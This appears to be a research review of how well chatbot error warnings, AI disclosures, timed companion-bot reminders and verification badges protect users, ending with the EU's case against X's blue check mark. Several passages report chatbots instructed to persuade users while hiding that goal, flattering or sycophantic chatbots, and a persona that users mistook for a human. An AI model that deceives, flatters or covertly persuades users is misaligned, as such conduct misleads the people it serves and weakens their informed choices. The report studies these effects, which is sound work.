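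Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could not lower their trust further. They point out that the students gave its advice a weight of 0.15, half the 0.30 average in earlier research on advice. The comparison is loose because earlier experiments mostly used numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way towards the advice, while a student with two options can only switch or stay. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to give the same warning to people who start out trusting ChatGPT more.

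Members of the public did not respond to the notice either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 adults in the United States. Participants read a one-sided, ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. After a one-minute word puzzle, they rated statements about the economy and about their trust in AI-generated information.

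In the first experiment, with 603 people, one group read ChatGPT's notice straight after the article. They agreed with the article's claims no less than people who had read the article alone. This is moderate evidence that the notice didn't affect reliance, since the data were 5.8 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. For trust, the ratio was only 1.6, so it is unclear whether the notice creates a little general doubt.

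Another group read a longer, 174-word passage before the article on why AI output can be biased or false. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information but not their reliance on the article. In the second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues extended the passage to 301 words and added examples of invented experts and statistics, which the new article also contained. Trust fell again, but the drop in reliance (d = 0.25) was not statistically significant.

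A 77-word correction after the article said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and outlined the criticisms of the theory. It lowered reliance on the misleading claims by a d of 0.36. This was somewhat more than the advance warning did, but the difference was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that correcting an error works better than warning about the source. People who received both did not rely on the misleading claims significantly more than people who had never read them.

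A chat company can display the notice and even the long passage, but it cannot write the correction in advance because it does not know which answer will be wrong.

### Warnings about the chatbot's motives

However, three studies of persuasion found that general warnings had clear effects. In each, the warning was about what the chatbot was trying to do or whose side it was on.

In the policy experiment described earlier, from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With an AI label on a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, support rose by 13.1 points. Nearly everyone remembered the label, so its position and visibility can't explain why it didn't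 reduce persuasion. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

All three groups received the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without a label had some reason to expect persuasion. The extra information may have worked because it stated the purpose outright, revealed the method, or exposed the instruction to hide the goal. The experiment tested these together, so it cannot separate their effects. The researchers also chose 60 issues on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade.

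Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a similar reduction from a much less specific warning. Before a political conversation, some of their 3,208 American participants read that language models make honest mistakes but can also be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The chatbot then argued against the participant's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. Across two experiments, warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points. That was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbot had not moved people far to begin with. In the second experiment, one group also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this added no significant protection.

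Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's trust in generative AI as a whole. This is the reverse of the results for the flattering chatbot and the economics article, where trust fell but influence did not. Trust in a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of reliance on it. A company that showed only that its warning makes users more wary would not have shown that the warning protects them, and a warning that leaves overall trust unchanged may still do some good.

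Warnings do not always protect people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans who held a view that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told it to argue for the consensus and remain truthful. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

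The strongest version cut persuasion by 28%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up their original view entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw this one. If the economists are right, the warning kept some people from accepting accurate information. Relying less on AI answers helps only when the answers are wrong. An experiment has to include both right and wrong answers to show whether a warning helps people tell them apart, and none of these three persuasion studies did.

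The transcripts show that people who saw the strongest warning resisted by writing more and arguing more. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that they might simply stop listening to a source they considered biased. Participants in the British experiment who saw the chatbot's instructions also reported more counterarguing, and the medical students who saw ChatGPT's notice were slightly more inclined to write out their disagreement. A warning seems to have the best chance when the user already has something to argue with, as when a chatbot attacks their political opinion rather than assuring them that they treated their sister fairly. This would explain why warnings halved political persuasion and barely affected flattery, but no single experiment has yet compared the two, and the studies also differed in their wording, models and measures.

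### Why people can believe a warning and ignore it

Researchers have offered several explanations for warnings that lower trust but not influence, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a banner affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works through feelings. Their data fit this, since people who saw the flattery warnings felt just as understood and cared for as people who didn't. They also cite research finding that flattery between humans still influences people who recognise it as insincere. But nobody has tested the explanation directly. That would require changing how understood people feel while keeping the advice the same, then seeing whether the advice influences them less.

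People may also accept that a warning is true but assume that it applies to somebody else, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Spearing and colleagues similarly suggest that their participants expected to notice any misinformation and so saw no need for the passage about AI errors. Neither team tested this. Researchers could do so fairly simply by asking people before the chat how likely the bot is to mislead them and to mislead others, and then comparing a general warning with one about the user's own question.

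Lack of knowledge is a somewhat better supported explanation. A reader who distrusts an article on tax policy may still not know what is wrong with it. Spearing and colleagues designed their second experiment partly to test this, and people who received both the advance passage and the correction relied on the article less than people who received only the passage. This result fits the idea that readers need facts to act on their doubts, though the correction might have helped for other reasons, such as the authority of fact-checkers.

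Chatbots may mislead users despite a warning even when feelings and overconfidence play no part. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users, who update their beliefs after each reply exactly as probability theory prescribes. Some knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and had to estimate how strongly from its replies. They became confident in a false belief much less often than users who suspected nothing, but it still happened. When the chatbot was extremely sycophantic, users could tell from its replies and grew skeptical. Because simulated users have no vanity, the result shows a limit on what the information in a warning can achieve, but not how often real people run into that limit.

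Most worryingly, a warning may raise trust because users take it as a sign of openness. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar names a "transparency paradox" as one reason current disclaimers often fail. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label may make users wrongly feel they understand how the system works, a feeling that earlier studies have linked to greater reliance on AI advice. Blanchard and colleagues cite consumer research in which thinking about a seller's tactics made the seller seem more credible, as long as the tactic itself seemed credible.

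So far the measurements do not support the idea for the average user. Trust fell under both flattery warnings and did not change significantly under the AI disclosure or the ChatGPT notice. Orchinik and Rand estimated a drop of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and their confidence interval excludes an average rise of more than 0.7 points. Trust could still have risen among some users while falling among others. These averages also do not show how people interpreted the company's reasons for showing the warning. Blanchard and colleagues list as unstudied whether users take a disclaimer from an organisation's chatbot as honest or as a tactic.

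### Who took part and what they did

These experiments share several limits, some of which probably make the warnings look more effective than they are. Most participants were paid members of online research panels. Several studies excluded people who failed attention or consistency checks, so the remaining participants probably read the screen more carefully than people do in everyday chatbot use. In the banner experiment, 62% of participants were women and 60% were between 25 and 44 years old. Results from this group may not apply to older people or to those who rarely use chatbots.

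Each participant in these studies also saw the warning in only one session. A banner that lowers trust slightly on the first day may have less effect after a month.

The measures are mostly answers on a scale. Participants can easily agree that "I should apologize", and Ibrahim and colleagues did not check whether they later did. Orchinik and Rand came a little closer to measuring behaviour in their housing experiment, where participants also chose which of two charities should receive 100 dollars, but they combined that choice with four attitude ratings. The experiments on flattery, misinformation and persuasion did not record whether anyone opened another source, even though the purpose of "Check important info" is to get users to check. Participants had little reason to do so, because a wrong belief about tax policy or housing had no consequences for them in the study. A customer about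 to book a flight has more to lose and might respond to the same notice differently.

The null results for AI disclosures are the least general. In the British experiment, nearly everyone knew even without a label that they had talked with an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. The same was probably true of people who signed up for a study and saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" above the chat. These experiments show that users who already know they are talking with an AI aren't protected by reading it again. They leave open what a permanent, plainly worded disclosure would do for someone who is unsure, as Thongbue Wongbandue was.

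## Repeated warnings and timed reminders

Someone who uses ChatGPT every working day sees the warning in its footer hundreds of times a year, a level of repetition that a single-session experiment can't reproduce. The best evidence on repetition comes from computer security, where researchers have tracked people's responses to warnings over days and weeks. Those warnings were mostly pop-ups about risky apps and websites, so only some of the findings apply to a line of small print under a chat.

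### How attention fades

Habituation is the fading of attention to a signal that is repeated without consequence. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a theory from 1970:

1. The first time a person sees a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it.
2. When a similar warning appears, the brain compares it with the model, automatically and unconsciously.
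3. If the two match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning itself.
4. Further repetitions make the model stronger and more stable, so attention keeps falling.

People start responding less to a repeated warning almost immediately. In *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues that found a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure. Withholding the warning for a while can reverse this habituation, because the viewer's mental model of the warning weakens. Changing the warning's appearance can also reverse it, because the new version no longer matches that model.

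Vance and Jenkins's team followed the decline in fifteen people, who lay in a brain scanner once a day for a five-day working week and rated the severity of warnings shown for three seconds each. Twenty warnings always looked the same and appeared four times a day. Another twenty changed between appearances, for instance by gaining a red background or jiggling. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week, though more slowly for the warnings that changed.

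The same researchers then tested whether people also stop obeying warnings. They analysed data from 102 students who installed three apps a day from an online store on their own phones, on 15 weekdays. Before each download, a screen listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to refuse any app with permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students did not know that the researchers ran the store and had checked that the apps were safe.

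At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warning kept changing refused 76%. The researchers' statistical model shows how small losses accumulate. For the unchanging warning, leaving out recovery after a break, it gives:

log-odds of refusing = 2.082 − 0.027 × number of warnings already seen

Odds are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of installing, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. Before any warnings, the odds are e^2.082, or about 8 to 1, which is an 89% chance of refusing. Students saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday, or about 71 in three weeks. After 71 unchanging warnings, the log-odds are 2.082 − 1.917 = 0.165, which is a 54% chance of refusing. For the changing warning, each exposure lowered the log-odds by only 0.012. A break of a day or more raised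 the log-odds by 0.787, about as much as 29 unchanging warnings had lowered them. This estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero.

Fading attention may be only part of the reason for the decline. Students who installed a risky app saw nothing bad happen, so some may have read later warnings and decided they were safe to ignore. But students in both groups could learn this, so it doesn't easily explain why the changing warning did better.

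### Warnings that look like everything else

People can tune out a warning they have never seen before if it resembles something they see often. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 people recruited online, who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click it away to continue. Once during the task, a security warning appeared instead. Half the participants got it after their first picture, before seeing any score boxes, and the other half got it after their fifteenth, after dismissing 14 score boxes.

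One of the warnings, a request to use the person's location, looked very much like the score box. The reported odds imply that about 25% of people accepted it when it came first and about 46% when it came after 14 score boxes. Acceptance of a somewhat similar-looking request to install a browser add-on rose from about 25% to 39%, a borderline result. Acceptance of two messages that looked quite different did not change significantly, but few people accepted them in either position, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

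To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 score boxes as at the start, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study with similar results. Warnings lost less of their effect when they looked different from routine notifications or required a different kind of response.

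### Browser warnings that most people obey

Repeated warnings can still work well. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Each warning filled the page, and the user could either leave or click through to the site. Malware warnings concerned sites that spread harmful software, and phishing warnings concerned sites that trick people into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity, which can mean an attack but often results from a mistake by the site's owner.

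| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back at most warnings of every type except Chrome's SSL warning. Akhawe and Felt doubt that Firefox's SSL warning did better mainly because of its appearance, which included a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in the title. Malware and phishing warnings also looked different in the two browsers, but the gaps there were much smaller. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely when their identity check failed, so its count left out many warnings that people might have obeyed. This could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the two SSL warnings.

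Firefox and Chrome also differed in how often they repeated the warning. By default, Firefox remembered that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspect site but visits another nine times. This person would click through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). Chrome's click-through rate would therefore be higher even if its users behaved the same way as Firefox's, and they may also have paid less attention to warnings because they saw more of them.

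Chrome users were quickest to dismiss the most common type of SSL error. It made up 56% of warnings, and users clicked through 82% of the time, half of them within about 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of warnings, and users clicked through 57% of those, half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they could not follow individual users over time, and the types of error differ in more than frequency.

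A better design can lead more people to act safely even if they don't understand the warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues at Google redesigned an SSL warning and tested it in the field. Nearly 30% more users chose the safe option, although the researchers say they failed to make the warning well understood.

### What applies to a chat footer

Users are likely to become habituated to a chat footer because it looks the same every day, appears under good and bad answers alike, and is usually followed by no noticeable consequence. Users who don't spot an error in an answer have no reason to connect it with the footer. The small grey type also resembles copyright lines and other text that people rarely read, so new users may already be used to ignoring it.

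But the figures from the app and browser studies cannot be applied to a footer, because those warnings interrupted people in the middle of a task and required a decision. A footer does neither, so it may start with much less attention than a pop-up and therefore have less of it to lose. The 87% who obeyed the app warnings at first had also just learned exactly which permissions were dangerous, while a ChatGPT user learns only that an unspecified answer may be wrong.

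Older browser indicators that didn't interrupt users are a closer comparison. Akhawe and Felt describe an eye-tracking study in which none of 16 people looked at the lock icon in the address bar while browsing normally. In another experiment, researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails with links to fraudulent sites. Ninety percent of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning fell for the fraud, compared with 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning and none who saw Firefox's. These were small laboratory studies of old browsers, but they suggest that a warning line that never interrupts works poorly even before repetition weakens it.

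Putting more detail behind a link is unlikely to help much. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, even though the warning filled the whole page.

Chatbot studies have only begun to address repeated warnings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that points out manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies. Participants engaged most with notices inside the conversation and rarely used a panel that stayed on screen, which they found overwhelming and the designers removed. Participants also thought repeated warnings could become a burden, and most preferred not to be interrupted repeatedly. The panel contained far more text than a footer, so its failure doesn't show that a one-line footer would fail too. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field study of risk notices during chatbot use, recommends limiting redundant notices and letting users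 control how often they appear. It leaves open whether people keep paying attention once the tool is no longer new.

### Reminder laws in New York and California

Two American states required companion chatbots to disclose repeatedly that they are AI while researchers were still studying repeated warnings. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws*, it likely covers any product built to form an ongoing, emotionally engaging relationship with users, whatever their age.

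The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Notices can be spoken or written and must state that "the user is not communicating with a human", but they don't have to mention AI or follow a set script.

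An earlier bill on the New York State Senate's website required a notice in bold capital letters of at least 16 points. The notice's second sentence was "It is unable to feel human emotion." The final version of the section doesn't include this sentence, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* still describes it as part of the required notice.

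The earlier bill also let people sue if they were harmed. Under the law as passed, only the state's attorney general can enforce the duty, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

California passed SB 243 in October 2025. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the law requires it to disclose that the user is interacting with AI and to repeat a notice every three hours, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. An operator that doesn't know a user's age therefore has no duty under this provision to send timed reminders.

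The three-hour reminder rule will reach few people. Someone who talks with a companion for two hours every evening would see New York's opening notice about 30 times a month but never a timed reminder. Someone who talks without a break from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. would see notices at 9 a.m., noon and 3 p.m. New York's section doesn't specify how long a pause must be to end an interaction, so an operator might restart the clock after a short break.

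Thongbue Wongbandue's conversation with "Big sis Billie" was so short that a three-hour timer might never have gone off. A notice on each day he returned to the chat would have had a better chance of reaching him. Most users, then, will repeatedly see the opening notice rather than the timed one, but much less often than people saw the warnings in the app study, and with a night's rest in between. This should slow habituation, but nobody has measured by how much.

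### The case against reminding attached users

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may fail or do harm. Both universities covered the paper, Michigan State in an interview with Campos-Castillo (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*) and UW-Milwaukee in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, which quotes both researchers.

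Several studies have found that people who feel close to a chatbot know it isn't human and form strong attachments anyway. If so, a reminder that it isn't human gives them no new information, like the AI label discussed in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

A reminder might even deepen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe that, since it isn't human, it won't judge or tease them. Confiding in someone increases feelings of closeness. Repeated reminders that the chatbot isn't human could therefore encourage users to reveal more, which also creates a privacy risk.

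This argument partly conflicts with the previous one. If reminders fail because users already know the fact, reminders shouldn't make users confide more either. A reminder could still affect users by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment, but then it might also weaken their attachment, as legislators hope. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

Reminders may distress even users who already know that their companion is artificial. Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people receive real comfort from a companion and are sad that it is artificial. Laestadius says that reminding an isolated person of this "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". In the most extreme case, the researchers fear that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point to a young person who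 died by suicide and expressed this wish in a final message.

Campos-Castillo also cites reports that two teenagers who died had written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both. These cases are a reason for caution, but they don't show that a reminder caused harm, how often reminders distress people, or whether the distress lasts.

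Part of the criticism concerns wording that New York dropped, so its law doesn't require it. In the interview, Campos-Castillo quotes the line about a chatbot being unable to feel human emotion as a current requirement. That line would probably hurt someone who feels loved by a companion more than a notice that they aren't talking to a human would.

Supporters of reminders made their case before the paper appeared, so they were not replying to it directly. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York lawmaker Alex Bores says that people know they are talking to an AI but start to react as if it were human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". The governor's announcement, carried by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, likewise lists the notices under the heading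 "Interrupt extended use".

On this view, the pause matters more than the information, so evidence that users already know the truth doesn't settle whether reminders help. But if the aim is to interrupt, a short delay or a suggestion to take a break might work as well without telling a lonely person that nobody is there. The banner experiment with 2,610 people offers a little evidence that text alone may not do much, since people who saw a warning about a flattering chatbot felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't.

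The two sides disagree most clearly about emotional conversations. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during them, and for the chatbot to pass users to human support if they show signs of danger. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think those conversations may be the worst time for a reminder, and that one might do less harm during a calmer exchange. They want research into when companies should send or pause reminders. A fixed timer sends them regardless of how emotional the conversation is.

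### Choosing an interval

None of the security or chatbot studies described here compared reminders every three hours with hourly or daily ones. Bores's argument supports interrupting people but doesn't explain why the interval should be three hours. In February 2026, nine months after New York adopted its rule, Campos-Castillo still said that ongoing reminders lacked strong research evidence. New York and California therefore appear to have chosen the interval by judgement, without a direct test of its effect on attachment, distress or attention.

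Research on security messages suggests that reminders work better when they don't interrupt a task. Schneier, in *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings*, quotes Vance as saying that showing messages at random moments carries "a high penalty" because the brain handles multitasking badly. Security Magazine reports that people paid most attention to security messages after watching a video, while waiting for a page to load or after interacting with a website. New York requires a notice at least every three hours, so an operator can show it a little early, while the user waits for a reply, rather than in the middle of a sentence.

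An operator can also change the notice each time, because New York dropped the fixed script. The app study gives some reason to expect that varied notices would hold attention longer, but its changing warnings used colours, symbols and animation to stop people installing a dangerous app. A brightly coloured, animated warning might get the attention of someone confiding in a companion, but it might also cause the distress that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe.

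## Verification badges and source links

Error warnings and AI disclosures appear on the same screen as verification badges and source links, which are meant to earn users' trust but can mislead them even when genuine. A verification badge is a small mark beside an account name, usually a tick, indicating that the platform has confirmed who is behind the account. A source link in a chatbot's answer suggests that the reader could confirm the answer elsewhere.

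### What a badge certifies

Twitter introduced its verification badge in 2009 after impostors posed as celebrities, and other large platforms copied it. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two risks that such badges address. An account may misrepresent who controls it or use a name that closely resembles someone else's. The badge does not protect against a thief who takes over a genuine account.

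Twitter's verification badge never certified who wrote an account's posts. Under the original system, someone else could write a celebrity's posts as long as the celebrity knew of the account and approved it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) against X, as Twitter is now called.

Users may draw broader conclusions from the same tick, such as that a human is writing to them or that the account's posts are reliable, but a traditional badge supports neither belief.

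### What users think it means

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 American adults in January 2023, two months after Twitter first sold its blue check mark to subscribers. The researchers asked an open question about what a "verified" badge meant to respondents, and about 61% wrote that the account holder is who they claim to be. These respondents often mentioned bots and spam accounts and used words such as "authentic" and "real". About 7% mentioned credibility or factual reliability.

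The respondents then chose from a list the requirements that they believed a verified account had to meet.

| Platform | Platform confirms identity | Account has a paid subscription |
|---|---|---|
| In general | 87% | 8% |
| Facebook | 75% | 9% |
| TikTok | 65% | 11% |
| Twitter | 52% | 57% |

Of the 299 people in the sample, 154 (52%) wrongly believed that Twitter's blue check mark still required proof of identity, and 170 believed that it required payment, which was correct. These numbers add up to 25 more than the sample, so at least 25 people believed that Twitter required both. Many people knew about the new price but not that Twitter had stopped checking identity.

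Twitter's new check marks were even less clear. Of the respondents, 80% said they did not know what the gold mark for businesses meant, and 87% said they did not know what the grey mark for governments meant.

Xiao and colleagues' data barely support their suggestion that older people and those with weaker digital skills may be slightly more likely to misunderstand Twitter's badge. Neither relationship was statistically significant, and the group with the second-lowest digital skills was wrong most often, at 65% compared with 46% to 48% in the other three groups. The participants came from a paid survey website and probably know the internet better than most people, so the general public may misunderstand the badge more often than they did.

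### Whether badges make posts more believable

Two studies from 2019 found that verification badges do not make tweets seem more credible. In *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, Vaidya and colleagues ran two surveys on tweets from accounts with and without a badge. According to Xiao and colleagues, respondents did not treat the badge as a sign of credibility or say they were more likely to share a verified account's posts. Edgerly and Vraga found that the badge had no significant effect on how credible people considered a news-related tweet or its source.

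But *What sets Verified Users apart?* (2019) cites earlier research in which badges did make posts more credible. It also argues that the badge's rarity and prominence led users to confuse authenticity with credibility, even though Twitter repeatedly told them that a badge was not an endorsement.

The 2019 surveys tested a badge that still required proof of identity, and they relied on what people said about posts and whether they would share them. A badge could have more effect when someone is deciding whether to answer a stranger's message or send money to a company, because those decisions depend more on who runs the account than on whether a particular post is accurate. A badge could therefore mislead people badly without making any post more believable.

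### A badge beside a chatbot

Meta created the chatbot "Big sis Billie" and ran its account, so the blue check mark correctly indicated that the profile was not an imitation. But the check mark didn't show whether a woman was typing, which is what a user who asks whether Billie is real wants to know.

Platforms have given users reasons to associate verification badges with real people. According to the European Commission, X wrote in documents supporting a 2023 risk assessment that subscribers' check marks are intended to indicate "that a real human operates an account". Meta required government photo ID for its paid creator badge on Facebook and Instagram when the Commission looked at the scheme in June 2024. A user who knows that rule could reasonably conclude that a badged profile with a woman's name and face belongs to a woman whose ID Meta has seen.

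Companies have badges too, and few people would mistake a badged airline account for a single person. This mistake is therefore probably most likely when the account also has a human name and picture.

The idea that a badge can weaken an AI disclosure is an inference from how people understand badges on ordinary accounts. The surveys by Vaidya, Edgerly and Xiao did not cover AI personas, so they do not measure this effect. An experiment could measure it by randomly showing people one of four versions of the same chatbot profile, with a badge, an "AI" label, both or neither, and asking who writes the messages. If 90% correctly answered "software" with the label alone and 75% with both (invented figures), adding the badge would have lowered correct answers by 15 percentage points. The researchers would have to avoid telling participants beforehand that the profile belonged to a chatbot.

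### How X's blue check mark changed its meaning

Twitter (now X) kept its blue check mark but changed what it certified. The mark had been reserved for accounts that were "active, notable, and authentic", and applicants had to prove their identity. On 9 November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began to sell the mark for $7.99 a month. Impostors bought it at once, including one who posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. By then Eli Lilly had lost billions of dollars in market value, although Xiao and colleagues caution that the cause of the fall is hard to establish.

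Twitter stopped selling the verification badge after two days. When it resumed sales in December, it required a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old. X's later rules required an account to have a name and photo, to have been active recently and to show no signs of deception. The account did not have to belong to a named person, so anonymous accounts and invented characters could qualify. The European Commission gives the example of a verified account with the handle EcomDonaldDuck. Subscribers could submit government ID but did not have to.

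On 5 December 2025, the Commission found that this design broke Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users or impair their ability to make informed decisions. Its main reason was that the badge's appearance did not match the checks behind it. The badge looked almost the same as in 2009, and clicking on it opened a window with the words "This account is verified". The Commission estimated from X's staffing figures that reviewers spent an average of at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Other platforms used similar badges with stricter checks, which gave users another reason to misread X's.

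The Commission also objected to X ranking paying subscribers' replies higher without telling readers that the subscribers had paid for this. Twitter's old verified accounts had often been prominent because their owners were well known, so the higher ranking made paying accounts look notable too.

X explained the badge's new meaning on a help page three clicks from the timeline. If one user in five made each click (an invented figure), fewer than one in a hundred would reach the page. The European Commission concluded that the page was too remote to correct the impression the badge creates.

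The Commission found that X had known about the problem. Before the 2022 launch, Twitter employees had written a long warning about confusion and impersonation. In its own risk documents, X acknowledged that some users might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities. X told the Commission that it had done no research on how users understood the mark. X also earned money from subscriptions that included the mark.

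Further evidence comes from a fraud case in which a customer complained on X about a missing refund from a travel company and got a reply from a fake account with a badge. Xiao and colleagues also compared 2.85 million accounts before and after the change and found that those promoting cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain the blue check mark. They consider this a sign that some users were exploiting public confusion. But honest cryptocurrency enthusiasts may also have wanted to subscribe, so the pattern does not by itself show fraud.

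### X's defence

X made ten arguments, the most important being that news coverage, its own announcements and its help pages had made the average user aware of the change. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had called the explanation transparent in an early assessment and said that media coverage should have created some awareness. The European Commission replied that X had more than 100 million users in the EU, that the articles and announcements were mostly in English, and that people who joined later would have missed them.

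X also said that the Commission had never tested whether the average European user was misled, and that the survey by Xiao and colleagues was small, American and older than X's obligations under the Act. The Commission answered that the survey was sound, had since passed peer review and was only one piece of evidence. It also said that it did not need a consumer test, because it was obviously deceptive to call an account verified when nobody had verified it.

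X is right that the survey is weak evidence about Europeans in 2025. People may since have learned the badge's new meaning or forgotten the publicity. But the case against the wording "This account is verified" depends much less on the survey, because X acknowledged that it had not necessarily verified who the subscriber was.

X also accused the Commission of ignoring the study of credibility by Vaidya and colleagues. The Commission called the study irrelevant because the case was about who runs an account, not whether its posts are true. This distinction is sound, but the Commission also mentioned users' judgements of an account's "reliability" in its conclusion, and the study has some bearing on those judgements.

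X's other objections were mainly legal:

- The law was too vague, and the Commission had issued no guidelines on it. The Commission answered that the ban applies directly and needs no guidelines.
- The law protects decisions, and a user who merely sees a badge is not making one. The Commission answered that users decide whether an account is authentic.
- The old system had made mistakes too, and no system can avoid them. The Commission answered that Twitter had at least made a good-faith effort to verify accounts.
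- The Commission was forcing a particular method of verification on X and restricting its freedom to do business. The Commission answered that X need not verify anyone, but may not say that it has when it has not.
- Using X's risk assessments against it would encourage platforms to write less in them. The Commission answered that ignoring them would turn the assessments into a formality.

The point about risk assessments is serious, because a company that expects a regulator to quote its admissions has a reason to test less and write less down. But X had not tested how users read the badge, so in this case there was little candid research to discourage.

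While the case was open, from 18 May to 23 September 2025, X showed users in the European Economic Area a translated banner about its check mark policies. X said the banner received over 90 million unique impressions. The European Commission found this insufficient because each user saw the banner only once and for a limited period, while the misleading badge stayed on the screen. An AI disclosure at the top of a chat has the same weakness if it scrolls out of view while a badge stays visible.

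### The fine and the court case

The 120 million euro fine was the first under the Digital Services Act. It included 45 million for the badge, 35 million for an inadequate advertising archive, and 40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The European Commission made Musk personally liable together with three of his companies.

The European Commission also told X to stop describing accounts as verified without a reliable check, explain the mark clearly and prominently in the interface, end the misleading boost in ranking and publicise these changes. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the badge and 90 to end the violation. The decision was part of a wider investigation, which also covers illegal content and information manipulation and was still open in January 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

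X submitted proposals for the check mark in March 2026, but a Commission spokesman gave no details of them (Bloomberg, *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says*, 2026). In July, the EU accepted X's plan to fix its violations (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). This may not settle the badge issue, because the decision required a formal action plan only for the advertising archive and researchers' access. Two weeks later, in a blog post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (*Renting credibility*, 2026) still described the mark as confusing and useful to scammers, and they considered the way X's algorithm treats it the greatest danger.

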